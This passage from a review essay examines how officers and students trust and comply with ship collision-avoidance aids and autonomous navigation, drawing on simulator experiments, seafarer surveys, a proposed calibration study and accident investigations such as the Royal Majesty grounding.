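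A projection would still help an officer who had seen the lamp, because she could compare the ship's future position with the boat's. It would also have helped with the misread route, because the students would have seen the ship pass behind the first vessel. So a projection can correct a misunderstanding of the plan, but it can also hide a gap in the plan from someone who has only the software's information.

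Transparency also has a limited effect when the supervisor has no means of control, as van de Merwe notes, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that alternative manoeuvres should be easy to carry out. If an officer sees what is wrong with the 30-degree turn but has to disengage the autopilot, work out a new course and enter it by hand, she could lose much of the time the display saved her.

### An experiment that could test calibration

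An experiment can show whether trust is calibrated only if the system sometimes performs badly. Each maritime study lacks something such a test needs. The 34 navigators compared several displays, but their task was interpretation and the traffic situations excluded technical failures. The seven students received poor advice and rated their trust, but they had only one display. The 2025 study tested the effects of its layers on awareness and satisfaction, but not on trust. Jose and colleagues let their four officers decline a manoeuvre, but gave the software every vessel's exact position.

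A better experiment could use the same simulators. Licensed officers would supervise a ship with two displays, one showing only the planned track and the other adding the system's reasoning and every vessel it had detected. Half the officers would start with each display, because early experience can affect later trust. With each display, they would face 20 encounters in open water and 20 on a fishing ground. The system would make one bad proposal in open water and five on the fishing ground, but the officers would not know how many to expect.

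The bad proposals should contain different kinds of error, and each needs a sign that an officer could notice. In some, the software would miss a wooden boat whose lamp was visible from the window, so the officer would have to look outside to catch the error. In others, it would mistake a vessel engaged in fishing for an ordinary power-driven one and wrongly propose standing on. The fuller display could expose this mistake because it would label the vessel's type.

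The officers would rate their trust in each area, and the researchers would record how the officers responded to each proposal. Officers could approve a turn early, so that impatience wouldn't be counted as distrust. The invented figures below show how a display that merely increases trust would differ from one that calibrates it.

| | Sound proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Trust in open water (1–7) | Trust on the fishing ground (1–7) |
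|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned track only | 90% | 60% | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Fuller display, if it persuades | 97% | 75% | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Fuller display, if it calibrates | 92% | 40% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The persuasive display would look better if the study measured only trust in open water. The benefit of the calibrating display appears in the drop in trust from 5.7 to 4.2 and in the bad proposals that officers stop. The study should report both measures, because trust might fall on the fishing ground while officers keep accepting the same turns.

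The main obstacle to such a study is the number of bad proposals it needs. If each officer saw six with each display, about 16 officers would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60% to 40%, assuming that decisions were independent and the display affected everyone equally. Officers differ, so the study would need more than 16. But six bad proposals in 40 encounters are far more than anyone should meet at sea, and officers would soon learn to look for them. One bad proposal per display is closer to a real watch, but would require about 95 officers under the same assumptions. That is nearly three times as many as took part in the largest experiment so far.

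## When do people follow an imperfect collision-avoidance aid?

Researchers at Colorado State University have run several experiments with a collision-avoidance aid that gave wrong advice in a known share of encounters. The participants were students, not officers, but they received enough wrong advice for the researchers to measure how often they followed it. The students followed roughly three-quarters of all the aid's advice, and were more likely to follow it when it agreed with rules they had just learned. They were poor at choosing which recommendations to reject.

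### The Caskade task

Pharmer and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance aid called Caskade in two experiments, which psychology undergraduates completed on their own computers in about 45 minutes. The screen showed the student's ship and one other ship in a crossing, meeting or overtaking situation. After 16 seconds, Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees either way. Students couldn't change speed or correct a turn later. Six seconds after the turn, they saw a score for how far apart the ships would pass, how closely they had kept to their course, and whether they had followed the rules.

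Each student faced 40 encounters, 32 of which needed a manoeuvre. In the first experiment, Caskade recommended the better direction in 28 of the 32 (87.5%) and the worse one in the other four. In the remaining eight encounters, it correctly advised staying on course. The researchers told students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, without giving an accuracy figure.

The students learned two simplified collision rules beforehand. Only the ship approaching from the other's left should manoeuvre, and it should pass behind, which usually means turning right. Caskade gave a left turn and a right turn three penalties each, between 0 and 1, for passing close, deviating from the course and breaking the rules. It then recommended the turn with the lower total. For example, if the penalties were 0.9 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.4 for a right turn and 0.1 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.3 for a left turn, Caskade would recommend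 turning left, even though this breaks the rules.

### A preference for advice that follows the rules

In the first experiment, students followed 82% of correct recommendations to turn right but only 61% of those to turn left. In the second, with 56 other undergraduates, they followed 82% of all recommendations to turn right and 70% of all those to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues also describe an earlier Caskade study from 2020, in which people followed 89% of recommendations to turn right and 63% of those to turn left.

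People steering without an aid don't always follow the rules. In *Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Williams and colleagues, 2019), 87 people recruited online steered a simulated ship past a cargo ship, and some broke the rules by passing in front of it. But a simple rule gives people an easy way to check advice. If the aid recommends a right turn and the rule requires one, they have little reason to hesitate. That check would not stop an officer from accepting the turn towards the fishing boat, since that turn follows the crossing rule.

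In the first experiment, students passed closer to the other ship when they rejected the aid's advice than when they followed it. The difference was much larger for right-turn advice, with average distances of 24 pixels when they rejected it and 63 pixels when they followed it. For left-turn advice, the distances were 43 and 51 pixels.

An officer could also have good reason to reject a left turn that Caskade would count as correct, because Caskade's calculation doesn't account for how the other ship might respond. When two ships meet head-on, each officer expects the other to turn right. If one turns left instead, they may steer into each other's path.

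### Did it help to explain what the aid considers?

The 2020 version of Caskade weighed only passing distance and deviation. For the first of the new experiments, Pharmer and colleagues added the rules to the calculation and told 72 students which three factors it included. A student who knows that the calculation included the rules, and sees the aid recommend a left turn anyway, can infer that the other factors outweighed them.

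Pharmer and colleagues conclude that compliance improved, especially with left-turn advice. However, they give two sets of figures for the 2020 study, one in their introduction and another where they compare the results.

| Advice followed | 2020 study (introduction) | 2020 study (comparison) | First new experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turns | 71% | 66% | 72% |
| Right turns | 89% | – | 82% |
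| Left turns | 63% | 48% | 61% |

If the 2020 figure was 63% rather than 48%, students followed left-turn advice no more often than before, and overall compliance barely changed. A rise from 48% to 61% would be substantial.

The students' responses to wrong advice are better evidence of improvement. They followed it 68% of the time, compared with 85% in 2020. An explanation that only made the aid more persuasive should have raised that figure. But each student saw only four wrong recommendations, and the mix of left and right turns among them may have differed between the studies.

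The paper is also inconsistent about safety. Its results section reports an improvement, but its general discussion concludes that passing distances were equivalent and safety did not improve. The reported improvement was that students who rejected advice passed farther from the other ship than in 2020, which doesn't show that following the advice made anyone safer.

Even a clear improvement might not have come from the explanation, because the aid's calculation changed along with the instructions. An aid that penalises rule-breaking will tend to recommend more right turns, which people follow more readily, so overall compliance could rise even if nobody read the instructions. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same aid and tell only one group how it works.

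In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) used this kind of design for a different task. They analyzed data from 126 people recruited online, who moved a ship around a screen to find out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect and was right 87% of the time. Half the participants also saw the reason for its choice, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

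The reasons raised stated trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but didn't make people more accurate or significantly change how often they followed the aid. They followed wrong advice 74% of the time with reasons and 68% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may have learned little from the reasons that they couldn't see for themselves, since once they had picked the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time.

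### Confidence ratings and harder problems

In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, Caskade was less reliable, giving correct advice on 24 of the 32 turns (75%). Its errors were concentrated on the harder problems, where turning left or right would lead to similar passing distances. Half the students also saw a confidence rating for each recommendation.

| Problems | Displayed confidence | Aid correct | Students complied |
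|---|---|---|---|
| 9 easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| 12 hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The ratings brought no detectable benefit. Students who saw them followed 75% of the advice, compared with 72% for those who didn't, and passing distances and stated trust were also similar. Students with ratings followed more of the wrong advice (61% versus 51%), but the groups were too small to show whether the ratings did harm.

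Confidence scores have helped people decide when to rely on an AI in other laboratory tasks, and the table suggests why these ratings didn't help. The ratings varied by only 15 percentage points, while the aid's accuracy varied by about 40. A student who saw a rating of 77% couldn't tell that advice with that rating was always correct. Even the lowest ratings implied that the aid was more likely right than wrong, so they gave students no reason to turn the other way.

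People have used an imperfect aid better when it clearly signalled its errors. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) had 98 undergraduates identify ships through a simulated periscope, with a talking aid that was right only half the time. In one version, the aid's voice rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of its answer was wrong. Students who heard this version used the advice more accurately than those who heard a flat voice or random inflections. But the rising tone marked every error exactly, which no real system could do, especially for vessels it hasn't detected.

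Students complied with Caskade less when problems were harder. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite, because students' own judgement would be less reliable on those problems. The researchers suggest that students learned from their scores that the aid often failed on hard problems, and perhaps also overrated their own ability. Some of this drop in compliance was justified, since the aid was less accurate on hard problems, but students also followed its correct advice less often on these than on medium ones.

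Other experiments have found aids useful for difficult decisions, including those in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, where people sorted shapes into categories. One of that paper's experiments tested high and low reliability in separate blocks of trials, whereas Caskade's reliability changed from one problem to the next. People may find it easier to rely on an aid whose accuracy stays the same.

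### How much compliance would have been best?

Pharmer and colleagues wanted to bring compliance closer to the aid's reliability of 87.5%. Whether more compliance is better depends on how well people can spot the aid's errors. We can work this out by assuming that each of the 32 problems has one correct direction, anyone who rejects the advice turns the other way, and every mistake counts equally.

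A student who always complies is correct whenever the aid is, which is 87.5% of the time. A student who complies on a random 71% of problems, the overall rate in the introduction's account of the 2020 study, does much worse:

share correct = 0.71 × 0.875 + 0.29 × 0.125 ≈ 0.66

If students raised their compliance to 87.5% to match the aid's reliability, but chose at random which advice to follow, they would be right only about 78% of the time. They would follow correct advice in 76.6% of cases (0.875 × 0.875) and reject wrong advice in 1.6% (0.125 × 0.125). If people can't tell good advice from bad, they do best by following all of it, which here would make them right 87.5% of the time.

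Students in the first experiment were barely better than random at choosing which advice to reject, since they followed 72% of correct advice and 68% of wrong advice. At those rates, the average student rejected about nine of the 32 recommendations, but only one of those nine was wrong, and the student was correct about 67% of the time. Students in the second experiment also rejected about nine, of which three or four were wrong. They were also correct about 67% of the time, but would have been correct 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice.

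Rejecting advice increases the number of correct turns only if more than half of the rejections catch an error. Suppose all four wrong recommendations look odd to a student, but so do three correct ones. Rejecting all seven gives 29 correct turns, compared with 28 for always complying. If five correct ones look odd instead of three, rejecting all nine gives only 27.

People have also done worse than a reliable aid in other tasks. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. An aid that was right 95% of the time made most of them more accurate, but on average the group still did worse than the aid alone. People whose trust in the aid was high relative to their confidence in themselves improved most. A few people reached 100%, so it is possible to use the aid's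 good advice and still catch all its errors.

Following an aid more often reduces accuracy when the aid is worse than its user. If an officer would choose correctly 80% of the time on her own and her aid is right 60% of the time, always complying would lower her accuracy to 60%. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that Caskade was only slightly better than an unaided person, so even perfect compliance might not have helped the students much.

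The arithmetic is also of little use for judging collision risk, because a formula decided which advice was correct. In the first experiment, students passed almost as far from the other ship when the advice was wrong (51 pixels) as when it was correct (54.5). In the second, students who followed wrong advice passed 56 to 58 pixels away, while those who rejected it passed only 21 pixels away. Either these figures are swapped in the paper or the "wrong" advice was often the safer choice.

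### Why trust explains only part of compliance

Students who trusted Caskade more also tended to follow it more. The correlation was 0.45 in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations low because each leaves more than half of the variation in compliance unexplained. All three are still well above the average that Patton and Wickens found across studies. Students rated their trust only at the end, so some may have trusted the aid because they had followed it and scored well.

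A 2024 model by Wickens, Sargent and Walters gives one reason why people's trust in an aid can differ from their compliance with it. As Pharmer and colleagues summarise the model, four factors influence how much people depend on an aid: its reliability, its transparency, the difficulty of the problem, and the degree of automation (whether the aid only diagnoses the situation or also recommends an action).

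These factors don't necessarily affect trust and dependence equally. For example, lower reliability may reduce people's trust even though they keep complying, and a high workload may increase compliance without affecting trust.

When a problem is hard, people may rely on an aid more, even when they would do better alone, or they may rely on it less because they can see its errors. The second effect seems to have been stronger with Caskade. But the aid became less reliable as the problems became harder, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of reliability.

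### From undergraduates to officers

The students in the Caskade experiments had eight seconds to respond to one other ship, with no radar, chart or view from a window. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, tested a commercial aid in much more realistic conditions. Their 19 Swedish participants, seven of them students, worked through three-ship scenarios of about 25 minutes in a bridge simulator. The aid suggested changes of course or speed and could show how a manoeuvre would unfold. In interviews, participants described it as an advisory tool for visualising how the traffic could develop. The study does not report how often they followed good and bad suggestions.

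Officers know the collision rules far better than students who have just read two of them, so they might resist rule-breaking advice even more strongly, or be better at recognising when an exception is justified. They would probably also spot some of Caskade's errors more easily.

Experience may reduce the effect of bad advice but not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

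The Caskade students also had little to lose from mistakes, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests that participants may agree with an AI more readily when mistakes have no consequences. Officers might therefore follow wrong advice less often than the students did, but they might also reject good advice more often.

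## How far do seafarers and remote operators trust autonomous ships?

Officers have opinions about automation before a system ever recommends a course change to them. Surveys and interviews suggest that most officers trust the equipment they use now but doubt that autonomous ships will make the sea safer. They may also think differently about the system on their own ship, the systems that steer other ships, and the companies and authorities that introduce these systems.

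### Trusted equipment, mistrusted ships

The largest survey received about 6,900 responses from seafarers on Norwegian ships in 2023. Aalberg's talk slides, *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, give average scores on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The 2,016 bridge officers averaged 4.08 on statements about existing automation, such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems". Seafarers as a whole averaged only 2.19 on statements that autonomous vessels would make seafaring safer and that more automation on board would improve safety.

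The gap is large, but the two scores measure slightly different attitudes. The first is about relying on familiar equipment, and the second is about expected safety. An officer who expects autonomous ships to be exactly as safe as today's would disagree that they will make seafaring safer, and so would appear to mistrust them.

Trust in autonomy was lowest on domestic ferries, high-speed craft, small fishing vessels, and work and service vessels. It was also lower among bridge officers who were more committed to their profession. After Aalberg allowed for age, experience, ship type and several other factors, each extra point on a five-point commitment scale was associated with a 21% lower trust score. That is nearly half a point at the average trust score of 2.19. However, commitment averaged 4.67 and about half of the respondents gave the highest possible answer on pride, so few of them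 can have differed in commitment by a whole point.

Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), argues that this mistrust can come from an unspoken worry that seamanship and professional independence will be pushed aside. Or perhaps the most committed officers know best what their work involves, and their doubts are well founded. Fear of unemployment is harder to assess because the survey didn't ask about job security, but Aalberg saw little sign of this fear in interviews with ferry crews.

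### How ferry crews came to trust automation

Those interviews come from Norwegian car ferries with advanced automation. Aalberg spent nine days on three crossings, which took between 10 and 25 minutes, and interviewed about 30 crew members, 18 of them deck officers. The ferries had an auto-crossing system, which adjusts course and speed to keep the ferry on a set route. The system doesn't warn of collisions or avoid them, so the officer still has to watch the traffic.

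Aalberg, Holen and colleagues (2024), in *Does it do the same as we would?*, found that officers on these ferries were sceptical at first, came to trust the automation by using it, and sometimes relied on it too much. They judged it by whether it sailed as a good seafarer would. Officers can apply that test to every crossing they watch, but it can't show how the system will behave during a fault they have never seen. They could also misjudge a safe manoeuvre because they wouldn't have chosen it.

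Aalberg describes how some ferry crews deliberately ignored an alarm in fog. Near the quay, the system sounds this alarm so that the navigator takes over, and if nobody does, it makes an emergency stop and holds the ferry in place. The safety procedures require the navigator to take control after any alarm, but these crews let the ferry stop so that they had time to look around before docking. Aalberg leaves open whether relying on the emergency stop in this way was skilful adaptation or a drift into unsafe practice. That depends on how reliably the stop can hold a ferry in position, which crews can't learn from the occasions when it worked.

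Ferry crews trusted auto-crossing, yet ferry crews in the survey were among the most doubtful about autonomy. One possible explanation is that many of those surveyed had never used auto-crossing. Those who had used it could also switch it off, and one of Aalberg's interviewees saw a huge difference between a tool and a system that just takes over.

### From navigating to watching

Other ferry operators felt that automation had already changed their job for the worse. Veitch, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *From captain to button-presser*, interviewed five operators on ferries that had recently received automated navigation. The operators described themselves as a backup, pressing a button to start the automation and stepping in when something went wrong. The researchers linked this new role to boredom, loss of skill, stretched resources and friction within the organisation.

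Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2024) compared the accounts of five ferry navigators with those of nine technology designers in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. The designers saw the navigator as part of a larger control system, but mostly overlooked the skills and rules of thumb that navigators use on the spot. The navigators again called themselves a backup, taking over whenever the situation required it. A designer who expects orderly handovers may therefore leave out information that a navigator needs when taking over suddenly. Veitch and colleagues recommend making the system's calculations more visible.

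Five interviews can't show how common a problem is, or whether bored operators supervise badly. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports an experiment on remote supervision with navigators and video gamers. The time participants spent monitoring affected how bored they were, but this had only minor effects on their performance. Performance suffered more clearly when they supervised three vessels, had little time, or lacked a decision-support system. Neither group performed better overall. Boredom might do more harm over months of uneventful watches than it did in the experiment.

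### Supervising from the shore

Moving supervisors ashore can make them rely more on the technology without trusting it more. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, notes that remote operators lose the physical cues they would have on board and so depend more on the technology. An officer on the bridge who distrusts the radar can look out of the window, but a remote operator can only check it against other sensors, whose data arrive over the same link.

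*Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of what these operators would face. Man and Persson work for ABB, a company that sells ship automation. They visited ferries, remote operations centres and other sites, mainly in the Nordic countries, and drew on input from 44 maritime professionals, 27 with a background in navigation and 17 in engineering or other technical roles.

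Engineers said they could hear or smell some faults, such as burning insulation, before an alarm sounded. They would have only the data if they worked ashore. One remote centre had up to 13 screens at each workstation, and the connection failed during one of the researchers' visits. Specialists in remote pilotage thought a delay of more than about a second could be unacceptable during time-critical manoeuvres.

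Man and Persson report both too little trust and too much. As an example of too little, they cite navigators who doubted remote operation because the automated charging equipment and the alarms were unreliable. But engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false. If that is right, doubting the alarms shows well-calibrated trust rather than too little. As an example of too much, Man and Persson cite automation that changed mode without an alarm during a critical approach, so that the crew could only react. The crew may have trusted the system too much, but a careful crew could also have missed an unannounced change. Several participants blamed misplaced trust on not being able to tell what a system was doing, why, or what it would do next.

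Supervising several ships adds the risk of a "carryover effect", in which the operator applies what she knows about one ship to another. For example, she might think the water to starboard is clear because it was clear for the ship she checked a minute ago. One company imagined two navigators and an engineer looking after four to six ships, or two to three per navigator, which is close to the number at which performance fell in the supervision experiment.

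The participants also disagreed about who should be in charge. Some navigators wanted the people on board to keep control of manoeuvring for now, while an engineer at a remote centre thought the centre should have control from the start and hand it to the ship only when necessary. A supervisor who is unsure of her authority may hesitate to stop a bad turn.

### What captains and mates asked for

In the Norwegian survey, 1,009 captains and mates also answered an open question about autonomy. Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik analysed the answers with a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together, and identified 12 themes. *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) lists the themes with sample comments. The table groups them by subject.

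| Subject | Themes |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Reliability; backup systems; coping with different weather and traffic |
| Human control | The general need for reliable automation under human control; the ability to override it; people still being present; usable systems and training |
| Crews and their tasks | Competence and awareness; enough crew; important tasks such as maintenance and evacuation; emergencies |
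| Introduction | A gradual, controlled process |

The article presents these themes as 12 reasons for low trust, but Aalberg's thesis describes them as the factors officers consider important for introducing autonomy safely. An officer who asks for backup systems might trust a ship that had them. Only about half of the bridge officers in the survey wrote an answer, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest.

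Aalberg was surprised by how many officers worried most about their own skills. One complained that crews were getting lazy because they expected an alarm for everything. A ferry crew member in the earlier interviews said that auto-docking might work just as well as docking by hand, but that someone who had never docked by hand wouldn't have the feel for it when the system failed.

This fear is different from distrust of the machine, since an officer can think the software is excellent and still expect to lose her skills by using it. Better software would make the problem worse, because she would take over less often and get less practice. Explanations might help her follow the software's reasoning, but they can't give her practice at handling a ship. The people who predict this loss still have their skills. Testing their prediction would mean measuring how well officers handle ships by hand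 before and after years of using automation.

Concerns about crew size are partly about jobs that navigation software doesn't do. Officers asked who would maintain the equipment and who would evacuate the passengers. Even if a collision-avoidance system handled every crossing perfectly, a ferry with a smaller crew could have too few people to fight a fire.

### Other ships, and the companies behind them

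An officer who meets an autonomous ship has to trust a system she can't override. She needs to know what the other ship will do, but her own ship's display is little help because it explains only its own software's decisions. If nobody is on the other ship's bridge, she may not be able to find out by radio. One respondent to the Norwegian survey did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it took the bad-weather route that crewed ships use.

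A ship that follows the rules can still surprise other crews. Ferry captains told Aalberg that in some waters they customarily give way to large cruise ships because a ferry can turn more easily, even where the collision regulations (COLREGs) tell the ferry to keep its course and speed. They said that following the rules blindly could put them in danger. An autonomous ferry that had learned only the COLREGs would hold its course while the cruise ship's officers waited for it to turn. The same custom can mislead people who supervise software, as it did most of the students in Madsen and colleagues' simulator study.

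The evidence on trust in companies and authorities consists of comments rather than ratings. One officer wrote that automation "should not be used as an excuse to reduce safety staffing". Another wanted competent outsiders to assess safety and scrutinise companies' proposals. These officers have some reason to be suspicious. A company that operates a remote centre told Man and Persson that its business model depended largely on cutting crew costs, which it put at 50% to 60% of operating costs on short routes. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration has required the new autonomous ferries on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing, planned for autumn 2026, to run with minimal human intervention.

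In Lee and See's terms, these doubts are about purpose, or why someone built the system. A message about the crossing rule describes process, so it wouldn't reassure an officer who thinks the software is there to replace her lookout.

Aalberg thinks that clearer communication and letting seafarers try the systems could ease some of their concerns, but that other concerns need more development and research. Communication can help where seafarers are mistaken about what a system can do, but if an autonomous ship can't cope with four-metre waves, an officer is right to avoid it.

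### An assistant that was always right

None of these studies tested explanations. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) report the results of the "maritime assistant" survey they designed in 2025. They recruited current and former students of the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 had spent more than six years at sea.

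The respondents imagined being the master of a ship, called late to the bridge with another vessel already close. They looked at chart and AIS images and wrote down what they would do. They then saw the assistant's decision, with scores for how much speed and rudder had counted towards it. The first encounter had a clear solution. The second was more ambiguous, with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. The researchers had prepared the assistant's output, and it was always correct.

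After each encounter, respondents answered 11 of the 12 items in Jian's trust questionnaire on a five-point scale. They typically disagreed mildly with the negative statements (a median of 2) and were neutral about the positive ones (a median of 3). Their trust was cautious and did not differ significantly between the two encounters. Answers to the trust items were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 after the first encounter and 0.94 after the second.

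The eight items on the explanations and the assistant's usefulness were much less consistent, at 0.63 and 0.61. They appeared to measure three separate things, so an overall score for them means little. Even those figures may be too high, because the researchers reversed the scores for two items that correlated negatively with the others. The two items were about whether the assistant was predictable and whether respondents would override it if they disagreed. Reversing them raises the alpha, but it also means that finding the assistant predictable lowers a person's score.

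The paper appears to make two mistakes in its account of trust. It says the favourable items were reversed so that higher scores would mean more trust, but reversing them would do the opposite. This matters little, because a neutral 3 stays a 3 when reversed, and the direction of the scale can't create or hide a difference between groups. The paper also gives 0.936 as the p-value for the comparison between encounters, which is exactly the alpha for the second encounter, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The exact strength of the comparison is therefore unknown, although the answers to the two encounters followed similar patterns.

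Trust didn't differ significantly by age or experience either. But each age group had only 10 to 19 people, and the age difference in the busier encounter was close to significant (p = 0.062). The survey doesn't support the idea that older seafarers trust automation less, but it is too small to rule that out.

Respondents seldom reported changing their plans after seeing the assistant's decision. Their own plans already matched the correct ones in most cases, so they had little to change, and the result is not clear evidence of either independence or distrust. Measuring appropriate reliance requires cases in which either the respondent or the assistant is right, but not both, and the survey had few of them.

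The survey also can't show whether the explanations affected trust. Everyone saw them, and nobody rated their trust in the assistant beforehand.

In written comments, respondents worried about faulty sensors, GPS jamming and encounters that develop in several stages, where the assistant's solution to one problem might create another. Some thought the assistant would give young officers the confidence to make safe decisions, while others expected them to stop thinking for themselves and never learn to judge traffic. Both could happen to the same officer, who would make safe decisions for years with the assistant's help but have little judgement of her own to rely on when its sensors failed.

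## How can anyone tell whether a ship's automation deserves trust?

An officer can match her trust to a system's performance only if someone has found out how well it performs. The evidence can come from accident investigations, records of ships in service and tests. Accident investigations show in great detail how a system can fail, but they don't show how often it does.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

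On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island on its way from Bermuda to Boston, with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

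About 52 minutes after the ship left port, its GPS antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west. The autopilot steered by the estimates, and the map on the radar screen kept showing the ship on its planned track. The ship drifted at an average of only half a knot, but for more than 33 hours.

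Several things could have alerted the officers:

| Possible warning | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|
| GPS receiver's own alarm and display | The alarm chirped for one second. The letters "DR" and "SOL", which meant that the satellite position was gone, stayed on a small screen behind the main console, where nobody noticed them |
| Invalid-data marker | The receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's makers hadn't programmed it to read the marker |
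| Position alarm | It compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, and both used the same compass and speed log |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | The officers copied them from the GPS receiver |
| Depth alarm | Someone had left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of 3 |
| Buoys | The chief officer apparently mistook a different buoy on the radar for the one he expected. The second officer never saw the next one, but told the master he had |
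| Lookouts | They reported unexpected lights, then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer took no action |

The position alarm had usually sounded when the GPS signal was poor, so the officers probably took its silence to mean that the position was good. This time it was comparing two nearly identical calculations, so it would have stayed silent however far the ship drifted. A check on a collision-avoidance system could fail in the same way. If a second program recalculated the 30-degree turn from the same radar and AIS tracks, it would also miss the wooden fishing boat and approve the turn.

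The ship also had a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land. It showed the correct position where the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C with the GPS twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but by then the ship had probably drifted about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers weren't deliberately cross-checking the two. They may have thought it unnecessary, because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. The NTSB also cited the research on complacency. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

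A status display on the main console would probably have helped the officers that night. If it had shown that the positions came from dead reckoning, they would have had a reason to look at the Loran-C. Explaining the autopilot's steering wouldn't have helped, because the autopilot had calculated that its heading kept the ship on track. The explanation would have matched that calculation but been wrong about where the ship was.

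An independent check would have helped most, because it would not have depended on anyone reading a label. The GPS and Loran-C positions diverged at half a knot, so an alarm set to sound when they were two miles apart would have gone off after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding.

Explaining the equipment during training might also have prevented the accident. The NTSB thought the officers probably didn't know about the position alarm's weakness. Anyone who knew that the two positions it compared relied on the same compass and speed log could have worked out that the alarm would miss this kind of fault.

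### Alarms that were off

The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has investigated more recent accidents in which basic safeguards were missing. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) concerns a ship that ran onto a Scottish island at 3:32 one morning in July 2021. The officer of the watch was alone and asleep after drinking alcohol, according to Marine Industry News' *Cargo ship grounded after ‘drunk’ watch officer fell asleep*. The watch alarm, which sounds if the officer shows no sign of activity for a set time, was not working. A lookout or a working alarm could have woken the officer, but explanations and status displays are useless to someone who is asleep.

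The prawn trawler Crystal Stream struck an underwater obstruction in a Scottish loch just after midnight in June 2025, and its skipper then beached it deliberately. MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the fishing vessel Crystal Stream (LH 147)* (2026) records that the boat was beyond repair. The boat's watch alarm was not connected to the autopilot and was not operating, according to IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026). A status display might have helped if a warning light had prompted someone to repair the alarm before the trip, but a working alarm would have mattered more for a lone, tired watchkeeper.

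People can also provide an independent check. Before the cargo ship Muros grounded in 2016, the master told the officer of the watch to revise the route but never saw or approved the new one, which crossed a sandbank. gCaptain (2017) quotes MAIB's finding that safeguards against grounding were "either overlooked, disabled or ignored".

In October 2023, the cargo ships Polesie and Verity collided in the North Sea, and five of Verity's seven crew died. MAIB blamed poor watchkeeping and ineffective avoidance manoeuvres, according to Nautilus Federation's *Poor watchkeeping blamed for fatal North Sea Verity–Polesie collision* (2026). A system that detected the danger and proposed an early turn might have helped prevent the collision. Explaining the proposal would have helped only if an officer had doubted the turn or misjudged which ship should give way. Officers who weren't watching the traffic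 would have needed a loud alarm instead.

The fair comparison is between automation and real officers, who sometimes fall asleep on watch. But a programming fault affects every ship that runs the same version of the software, whereas a drowsy officer endangers one ship at a time.

### What a service record can show

The Royal Majesty's officers could look back on three and a half years of good GPS positions. That record was fair evidence that the GPS seldom failed, but it gave them no evidence that anyone would notice a failure.

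Even a perfect record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system has worked *n* times in similar conditions without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. After 200 turns without a failure, the system could still fail on up to about 1.5% of turns. Showing that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 turns without a failure.

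An average can also hide the conditions in which a system does badly. Suppose software makes 950 proposals in open water, of which 99% are sound, and 50 on a fishing ground, of which 80% are sound. Overall, about 98% are sound, but an officer who relied on that figure would trust the software far too much on the fishing ground.

Failures can also be hard to find, because the software's log has no entry for a boat it never detected. Counting missed boats requires a separate record, such as a lookout's notes or camera footage that people review afterwards.

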